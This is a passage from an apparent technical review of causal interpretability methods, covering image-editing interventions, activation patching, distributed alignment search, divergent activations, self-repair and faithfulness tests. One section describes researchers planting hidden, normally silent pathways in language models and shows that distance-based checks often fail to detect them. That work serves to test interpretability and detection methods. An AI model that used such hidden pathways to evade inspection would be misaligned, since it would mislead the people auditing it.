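(1/n) Σₖ |slope of f at Iₖ|

If the property has only two states, this reduces to |f(I₁) − f(I₀)|, which is close to an earlier measure called the causal concept effect. The gradual version can also detect effects that reverse. Suppose someone's hair changes from brown to grey to platinum blond, and a network's estimate of their age rises and then falls back to where it started. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour has no effect. The gradual version detects the effect because it uses absolute slopes, so the rise and fall do not cancel.

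Penzel and Denzler tested the method on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened the fur or the background in a photograph of a dog:

| Training photographs | Score for fur | Did darker fur change the label? | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 |
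| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 |

The changed labels clearly distinguish the two biased networks from the unbiased one, but the scores barely do, since the unbiased network's score for fur is only about 10 per cent lower. Averaging the outputs over ten dark cats whose fur the editor whitened gave a clearer contrast, with 0.0064 for the unbiased network and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the biased ones. Every effect in the table was statistically significant, even the smallest, so the test shows that the output follows the order of the pictures, but not that the effect is large.

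The scores also depend on the editor. Each step increases the guidance scale rather than changing the colour by a fixed amount, and the same settings changed different animals' fur at different points in the series. Part of the difference in scores between fur and background may come from how strongly the editor changed each region.

The method also works without an editor. Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into pictures of melanomas to study skin lesion classifiers. One type of network scored 0.0053 after training on biased data and 0.0006 after training on unbiased data, and the biased version began to classify the melanomas as healthy. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable and found that CLIP, an image-and-text network, recognised them best from the side. The turntable rotated the real object, so the pictures were certain to be realistic.

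### When the editor makes a mistake

Penzel and Denzler found that instructions to darken the background sometimes darkened the animal instead, or replaced it with a different one. Such errors become part of the explanation. Suppose an edit should change a property from x to x′ but also changes another from z to z′. The measured effect is then

f(x′, z′) − f(x, z) = [f(x′, z) − f(x, z)] + [f(x′, z′) − f(x′, z)]

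The first bracket is the effect the user wanted, and the second comes from the editor's error. Running the network gives only their sum. Averaging over many pictures does not help if the editor makes the same mistake each time, as it may when its training data contain the same correlations as the network's.

Penzel and Denzler recommend that people look at the edited pictures. A person would notice if an edit had replaced the dog, but might miss a slight change in texture that the network responds to. For the backgrounds, they abandoned the editor and darkened the edges of the pictures with a simple formula. That sometimes darkened part of the animal too, which may be why the unbiased network then mistook some dogs for cats.

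### Inputs with named parts

Some inputs already consist of parts that have names. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a drug usually attaches to a particular region of it, the binding pocket. Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, used this to audit three networks that predict whether a drug binds to a protein. They changed some of the amino acids in the pocket, then the same number elsewhere in the chain, and compared the effects. If m₁ is the median change in the output for the pocket and m₂ the median change for the other places, the score for one protein and drug is

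|m₁| / (|m₁| + |m₂|)

A score above 0.5 means that the pocket matters more. They changed amino acids either by masking them with the letter X or by substituting others with similar chemical properties:

| Network | Predictive performance (AUROC) | Score with masking | Score with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

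The networks predict about equally well, but TAPB responds more to the pocket than the other two do. Tarantino and colleagues emphasise that the order of the networks is the same under substitution and masking. However, TAPB depends more on the pocket than on the rest of the protein under substitution, but less under masking. Naming a part of the input specifies where to intervene, but the researcher still has to choose the new value.

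Spacing also weakens the comparison. On average, 92 per cent of the chosen amino acids in the pocket had a chosen neighbour, compared with 20 per cent of those chosen elsewhere, which were scattered along the chain. A network that reacts strongly to scattered changes would therefore get a low score for reasons unrelated to binding. The audit also needs a reliable map of the pocket, and only 208 of the 379 proteins had a usable one.

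### Criteria for a well-defined intervention

An intervention on an input is well defined, and useful for explaining a prediction, if it meets these conditions:

- **It specifies the new input.** "Remove the bird" is not enough when the share of correct labels afterwards ranges from 4.4 to 26.4 per cent.
- **The replacement is the alternative the user has in mind.** More snow is the wrong replacement for testing whether a classifier relies on snow.
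- **It specifies what happens to related concepts.** Hair may turn grey or stay dark when a face gets older, but gender should not change.
- **Other reasonable ways of making the same change give similar results.** If they do not, as with masking and substitution in TAPB, the explanation should report both.
- **A control of the same size and shape has little effect.** Black squares beside a visible tumour fail this test.
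- **It adds concepts as well as removing them.** Otherwise it will miss a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer.
- **Someone has checked the result.** An instruction to darken the background is no guarantee that the same dog will still be in the picture.

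## What counts as an intervention inside the network

Setting a hidden activation raises the same difficulty as setting a pixel, because someone has to choose the new value. A bad choice is harder to notice with activations. A photograph with a grey square looks strange, but a list of several thousand activations looks much the same whether or not the network could produce it.

Most of the research concerns language models, in which each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between word positions, and then a feedforward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from which the model finally computes a score for every possible next word.

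### Ablation, patching and subspace swaps

The common interventions differ in what they replace and where the new value comes from:

| Intervention | What it replaces | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The output of a neuron, head or layer | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The same | Its average over a dataset |
| Activation patching | The same | Its value in a run on another input |
| Distributed alignment search | Part of an activation, after a rotation | The same part from a run on another input |

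Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution, while activation patching is meant to change the information it carries. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes patching with an example. Researchers first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's output. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Patching from an unrelated prompt is also a form of ablation, called resample ablation.

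A concept may be spread over many neurons that also carry other concepts, in which case replacing whole neurons is too crude. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

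The answer is "true" if y is positive. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and want to change only its record of the first input to 1. Patching in h₁ from a run on (1, 1) gives y = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The patch fails because each hidden neuron mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂. Changing the first of these from 0 to 1 and rotating forward again gives the hidden values for (1, 1), and the answer becomes "true".

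Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. If R is the rotation and D selects the coordinates to swap, the new activation is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(1 − D) R h(target) + D R h(source)]

Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after a swap match what the algorithm would output after the corresponding change. The share of matches on new examples is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates, but the later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

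Even perfect accuracy leaves some doubt about what the swapped coordinates represent. Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent on a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The variable they tested was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the coordinates held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

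### Activations the network never produces

All these interventions show how a network normally works only if the network could be in the altered state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often don't test this assumption, and that some experiments multiply activations by up to 15. They call an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that natural inputs produce.

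Patching can cause divergence even when every number in the patch comes from a real run. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie in a disc of radius r around a centre c. One input gives the point c + (r, 0) and another gives c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron from the first input into the second gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

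The patched point is well outside the disc, though if the activations are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9 per cent of random patches fall outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes, some patches must fall outside the natural range. In such a box, each neuron's range doesn't depend on the other neuron's value, so any combination of values within those ranges can occur.

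Divergence also occurred in tests of three methods: DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and adding the average difference between two classes of input. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence doesn't always change the network's output. If the next layer multiplies activations by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change anything the layer computes. If the rest of the network uses only the sign of a coordinate, patching that coordinate from 5 to 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs without intervention, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless.

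Divergence is pernicious when it undermines the conclusion that a researcher wants to draw, for example by activating a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that each receive four activations:

k₁ = ReLU(0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)

k₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 0.5)

k₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The score is k₁ + k₂ + k₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activation patterns. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to the class B patterns to turn them into class A:

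| Activations (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) | k₁, k₂, k₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First class B pattern, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B pattern, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

After the intervention, both patterns count as class A, but the first gets its score entirely from k₃, which is zero for every natural pattern. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the difference vector carries the information the network uses to recognise class A. Mean ablation also produces a state unlike any real case in this network, because the average of the class A patterns, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0.

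A hidden pathway can also change how the network behaves later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a number v that comes from the context. After the intervention on the first class B pattern, the network switches to class C when v exceeds 0.75, instead of the 1.25 required without the intervention. An experiment with only small values of v would miss this change.

Makelov and colleagues show how swapping part of an activation can create the same illusion. Take a component with two activations (a, b), and suppose the rest of the network reads only b. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so b is the same for both. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. If p_A and p_B are the lengths of the two activations along v, then

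patched activation = (−1, 0) + (p_A − p_B)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes because b is now 1, even though b doesn't differ between the prompts. The diagonal combines b, which affects the output, with a direction that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect it. Patching the whole component gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, and this discrepancy is a useful warning sign.

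Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate. In a 2024 reply, several of the researchers who developed DAS disputed how often this happens in practice.

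### Planted pathways

It is hard to settle this dispute with ordinary models, because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

Here x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore inactive on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that raises u · x above b activates the unit.

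Some pathways used new units, while others pushed one or 64 existing neurons outside their usual range. The most difficult kind affected 128 existing neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and to choose "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including patching, DAS and average differences. They then repeated each one with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention had produced the intended answer but the answer now flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

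Measuring how far an altered activation is from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases on the gender task. The wrong-mechanism successes, which used a planted pathway, were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen scored the distances with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher distance than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to the local surface of natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas a genuine change of answer often takes a larger one.

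Treating small distances as suspicious instead wouldn't solve the problem, because on the verb task these distances scored close to chance in the Pythia models, from 0.47 to 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between activations, did better in some models but ranged from 0.32 to 0.73 on the gender task.

This is a problem for automatic checks at the site of the patch. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It classifies the divergence as pernicious if the patch also has at least a tenth of the effect being explained. But a patch that works through the normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish it from a patch whose divergence is pernicious.

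### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the layers after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the usual range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two answers.
3. Run it again, but force every later neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer.
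4. Divide the loss in margin by the typical margin on natural prompts.

If the intervention produces a margin of 4, forcing the neurons back reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 5, the result is 3/5 = 0.6. A harmless change that the later layers ignore scores zero. Liu and Chen also tried a variant that first moves each layer's activations to the nearest natural combination. The AUROC scores on the gender task were:

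| Model | Distance to nearest natural activation | Downstream test, neurons out of range | Downstream test, neurons in range | Variant, neurons in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The test is clearly better than distance when the pathway pushes individual neurons out of their range. This is partly by design, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because forcing a new silent unit back to zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. In-range pathways are a more demanding case. The variant helps with them in the Pythia models, but no method worked reliably for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word position, so it can miss a pathway through attention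 heads.

DAS is especially likely to find a hidden pathway because it searches for any direction that produces the right answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with out-of-range pathways present, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network's normal mechanism unless other evidence rules out hidden pathways.

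To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty on the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that represent the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and the planted pathways support this warning.

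Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of DAS's successes that depended mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent on the gender task. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

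### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the downstream test to the original models, and counted a success as suspicious if forcing neurons back into range removed more than a typical natural margin. For patching, average differences and ordinary DAS in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in any model and task, and in most cases none were. For the same interventions in Qwen2.5-7B, no successes were suspicious.

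They also ran DAS while excluding the direction it would normally find and one or more of the directions in which activations vary most. When they excluded one of these high-variance directions, DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes was suspicious. DAS probably still succeeded because the genuine information extends over more directions than the search excluded.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task were suspicious with one direction excluded. All of them came from interventions at the last word position and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

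The low rates are reassuring only for pathways that use out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used such neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range combinations. Unmodified models could contain many pathways that use in-range combinations and that the test would miss.

Whether a hidden pathway matters also depends on the claim being made. It matters for explaining why the model gave its original answer, but an engineer who wants to steer the model's answers may not care which route the effect takes.

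### Self-repair

An intervention can also make a component seem less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues patched the layers of their language model on 1,209 factual prompts and found that, in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the answer. They had expected it to be larger because the damage would spread. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

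A simple SCM shows how far this can go. Let x = u be the main component, let z be a backup, and let the output be y = x + z. The backup is zero as long as x equals u, and otherwise it takes the value u:

- In the normal run, y = u + 0 = u.
- Under do(x = 0), the backup takes over and y = 0 + u = u, so the total effect is zero.
- Under do(x = 0, z = 0), y = 0, so the direct effect is the whole output.

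This case has the same structure as the example of two rocks thrown at a bottle. The main component fails the "but for" test, but it is an actual cause because removing it changes the output when the backup is held at its actual value. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causes may help decide which component is responsible.

Self-repair can hide most of a component's role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the three attention heads in GPT-2 that mainly supply the name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The correct name normally leads the other by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

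Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the size of the effect grows. Someone must identify the main heads first. The method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They prove that a method that examines only the intact model, one component at a time, cannot distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image model, using random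 changes of the same size as a control.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along, although the word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on when something breaks. In the normal run these components counteract the main signal, and an ablation removes the signal they were counteracting.

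To test this, they varied the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried more than half of the model's verdict. If such a neuron has the value a(x) for a statement and a(x′) for its partner, they define

m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2, Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Setting the neuron to v is then a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the other statement.

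This scale shows that zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose the neuron is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, so m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = −2 and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, which signals "false" four times as strongly as the false statement does. For the false statement, zero is a dose of 4, so the ablation strengthens the signal it should remove. Mean ablation is better on average, since the mean is usually close to the midpoint. But for a pair with values of 4.6 and 4.4, setting the neuron to its mean of 4 is a dose of −5 for the true statement.

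If a component switches on only after the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found a nearly straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

contribution = own part + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as a counterweight's would be. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two other doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

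This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied one task in the four models, and in GPT-2 three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the law. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in another model. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress the answer became less active. When the researchers cut only the direct input from the removed heads to the backups, the backups did not respond, which suggests that the signal also reaches them by other routes.

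Under either account, a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a component has a small role. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation. Self-repair also complicates Liu and Chen's test. When they force neurons back into range, later layers may respond to that change, so the measured loss may not equal the contribution of the unusual activity.

### Changing a neuron only through the input

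*The Tangled Web They Weave*, published in November 2026, proposes a way to avoid impossible activations altogether. Instead of setting a neuron to zero, one changes the input until the neuron reaches zero by itself. Every activation along the way is then one that some input produces. The procedure for switching off a group of neurons is as follows:

1. Calculate how each active neuron in the group responds to small changes in the input.
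2. Find the smallest change in the input that lowers all of them at the same rate. If none does so exactly, use the closest approximation.
3. Take a small step in that direction and recalculate.
4. Continue until the whole group is at zero, and compare the other neurons with their original values.

If J contains the derivatives from step 1 and u is the desired change in the neurons, the direction is J⁺u, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J.

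In the loan network, consider the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3. The smallest change that brings h₂ to zero is lowering the debt to 2. This also raises h₁ from 2 to 3, so the score becomes 6, whereas ordinary ablation holds h₁ at 2 and gives a score of 4. Moving income and debt to 4 each brings h₁ to zero, but it also raises h₂ to 2 and lowers the score to −6, compared with −3 for ordinary ablation.

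The method therefore cannot hold other neurons fixed, which is necessary to isolate a neuron's own effect. In terms of the SCM, it intervenes on the input, using a change chosen for its effect on a neuron. It also loses the direction of cause and effect. Switching off h₁ changes h₂ and vice versa, although neither neuron feeds into the other. In the paper's experiments, links run from later neurons to earlier ones as well as forwards. These links show which neurons change together as the input changes, but not which ones cause the others to change.

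Avoiding impossible states doesn't always require this sacrifice. Ordinary ablation of h₂ produced hidden values of 2 and 0, which is a possible state because an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 has the same values. The new method produced a different state because reaching it required a smaller change to the input. A possible state may also be unnatural, since the method accepts any input the network can process, including a negative debt or an image of random noise. The method therefore still needs a rule for which inputs are realistic.

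The search follows local gradients, so it can get stuck where a ReLU switches on or off, even if a suitable input exists elsewhere. The number of groups to test rises steeply with the number of neurons, and the experiments used only networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that classified points in a plane by quadrant. Untrained networks gave maps of links about as large as those from trained networks, so the size of a map is not evidence that the network learned the structure the map shows.

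## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

Here, an explanation is accurate if it matches what the network does under stated interventions. In the loan network, the gradient for debt correctly predicted the applicant's score for a debt of 2 but not for a debt of 0. It is therefore accurate only for small changes in debt.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a family of interventions and a tolerance, which is the largest error allowed. The definition also requires that the model's training included inputs or activations altered in the same way. An ordinary photograph classifier does not meet this condition when the intervention covers parts of an image with grey squares.

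### Plausibility and truth about the world

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a model. The generator's explanations may sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model computed. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people may act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

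An accurate explanation of a network can also be misleading about the world. The diabetes network that computes G − C responds to C, although C has no effect on diabetes. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) call an input like C a suppressor, which carries no information about the target by itself but helps the network remove noise from another input. They would not want an explanation to mark C as important, but a negative attribution for C is correct by the definition used here.

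Many tests of saliency maps measure how much a map overlaps with an outline drawn by an expert, which is a measure of neither accuracy nor plausibility. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared five attribution methods on 11 image networks with 7 to 303 million parameters. The outlines marked diseased areas in chest X-rays or animals in photographs. Larger networks did not reliably produce maps that overlapped more with the outlines, and some networks predicted well even though the overlap was close to zero. Either those networks relied on something outside the outline or the maps were wrong, and measuring overlap cannot establish which. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes a related criticism, that a fixed outline does not depend on the network being explained.

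### Measuring agreement

If a is the attribution of a component and s is the measured effect of intervening on it, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two simple scores:

agreement = correlation between a and s

error = average of |a − s|

Attributions can correlate perfectly with the effects they estimate and still have a large average error. For example, attributions of 3, 2 and 1 for effects of 30, 20 and 10 have a perfect correlation but an average error of 18. They rank the components correctly but underestimate each one by 90%.

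The choice of interventions matters even more. Take the bank's network that refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debts, and an applicant who has both. Occluding one input at a time gives each an attribution of 0, while Shapley values with a baseline of neither problem give each ½. To use them as predictions, one adds up the attributions of the inputs that change:

| Change | Actual drop in the output | Occlusion predicts | Shapley values predict |
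|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Remove the high debts | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion correctly predicts the effect of each single change, and Shapley values correctly predict the effect of the double change. No pair of numbers can predict all three, because both numbers would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. The actual-cause explanation, that the two facts together caused the refusal and neither did alone, fits all three rows.

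*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes eight published criteria in a common form and finds that they have different requirements. Some require attributions to predict changes in the score, while others require only that removing the highest-ranked inputs lowers the score quickly. The paper concludes that the word "faithfulness" doesn't specify which requirements to use, so two criteria can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

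### Explanations and predictions in 30,000 networks

Karimi and colleagues tested saliency maps by adding the map to their causal graph, with training choices and the input affecting both the map and the prediction. A training choice can influence the map directly or through the prediction. For one picture x, they compared the effect of a training choice on the prediction, Y_h(x) − Y_h′(x), with its effect on the map, E_h(x) − E_h′(x).

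If training affected a saliency map only through the prediction, altering the training without altering the prediction wouldn't alter the map. Karimi and colleagues therefore used a reference "explanation" that copies the prediction, so training affects both identically and has no direct influence on the explanation. They measured how far four saliency methods departed from this reference, using the collection of 30,000 small image networks.

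The relationship between maps and predictions was far from the reference, and the gap was larger in the networks that performed best. Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are likely to deploy those networks.

However, a good explanation should not follow the prediction this closely. Suppose one network computes y = x₁ and another computes y = x₂. For the input (1, 1), both predict 1, but the correct attributions are 1 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 1 for the second. The reference gives the same explanation for both. A third network, y = x₁ + 5, predicts 6 for this input, but its attributions should match the first network's because x₁ contributes the same amount in both.

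The gap may grow because accurate networks mostly give the same picture the same label, so training choices have little effect left on the prediction. If the networks still rely on different parts of the picture, their maps should differ, and the gap would grow even if every map were exact. The study gives good evidence that a map depends on how the network was trained and not only on what it predicts, but weak evidence that the maps are inaccurate. Showing that they are inaccurate would require comparing each map with how changing the pixels affects the prediction.

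*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies networks trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. Their saliency maps are usually sparser, but can change noticeably when a small change to the picture leaves the prediction the same. The paper treats this as instability, although the basis for the prediction may have changed too.

### A later test with watermarks

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 study on large networks. Even the smallest network that Cedro and Chlebus used has more than a thousand times as many parameters as any in the 2023 study. The closest later experiment is by Clark and colleagues, who also changed the training and looked at how that affected the maps.

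Researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

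Whatever the network had learned about the watermark, all five attribution methods gave the watermark area about twice the average attribution per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been informative during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results.

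Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour scale, so that 0 stood for the brightest value instead of the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was there. Part of the reason may be that reversing the scale turns a baseline of zeros from a black picture into a white one.

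Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend more on striking features of the picture than on what the network has learned. A bright watermark in an attribution map is therefore almost no evidence that the network has learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The result is weaker evidence that the maps are inaccurate. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the pictures had one, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark did affect their output and deserved some attribution. The three groups of networks should differ most in whether the watermark raised or lowered the score for "dog", but Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which hide this. A direct test would add the watermark to a photograph, record how much each network's score changes, and compare this change with the map.

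### Networks with random weights

Another control applies the explanation method to a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such checks for saliency maps in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, usually starting at the output and working back. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases.

*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the first check to a network that recognises crop diseases. It compares Grad-CAM, which combines the activation grids of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original map and the new one for 40 pictures:

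| Parts with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at the end | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad maps from a network with a random classifier look much like the original maps, even though that network cannot recognise a disease. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the check, and that its good scores for locating diseased spots should be interpreted in light of this partial failure.

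The failure does not necessarily mean the maps are inaccurate, because a network with random weights is still a function and its gradient is still correct. If the early layers keep their trained weights, the damaged network may respond to many of the same edges as the original, so accurate maps of the two would be similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding that similarity scores can stay deceptively high for such reasons.

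Sarpong and Commey call the two checks necessary but not sufficient. They are certainly right that the checks are not sufficient, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then drew a random map would pass both without explaining the network's predictions.

### The dead salmon

Causal methods need such controls too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain by chance, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

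*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first published in December 2025, argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. For causal methods, it relies on earlier work, including an exhaustive study of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random. It also cites the proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that methods which match a network to a hypothetical algorithm can succeed on random networks. The interventions are real in such cases, but the search covers so many possible matches that one of them fits.

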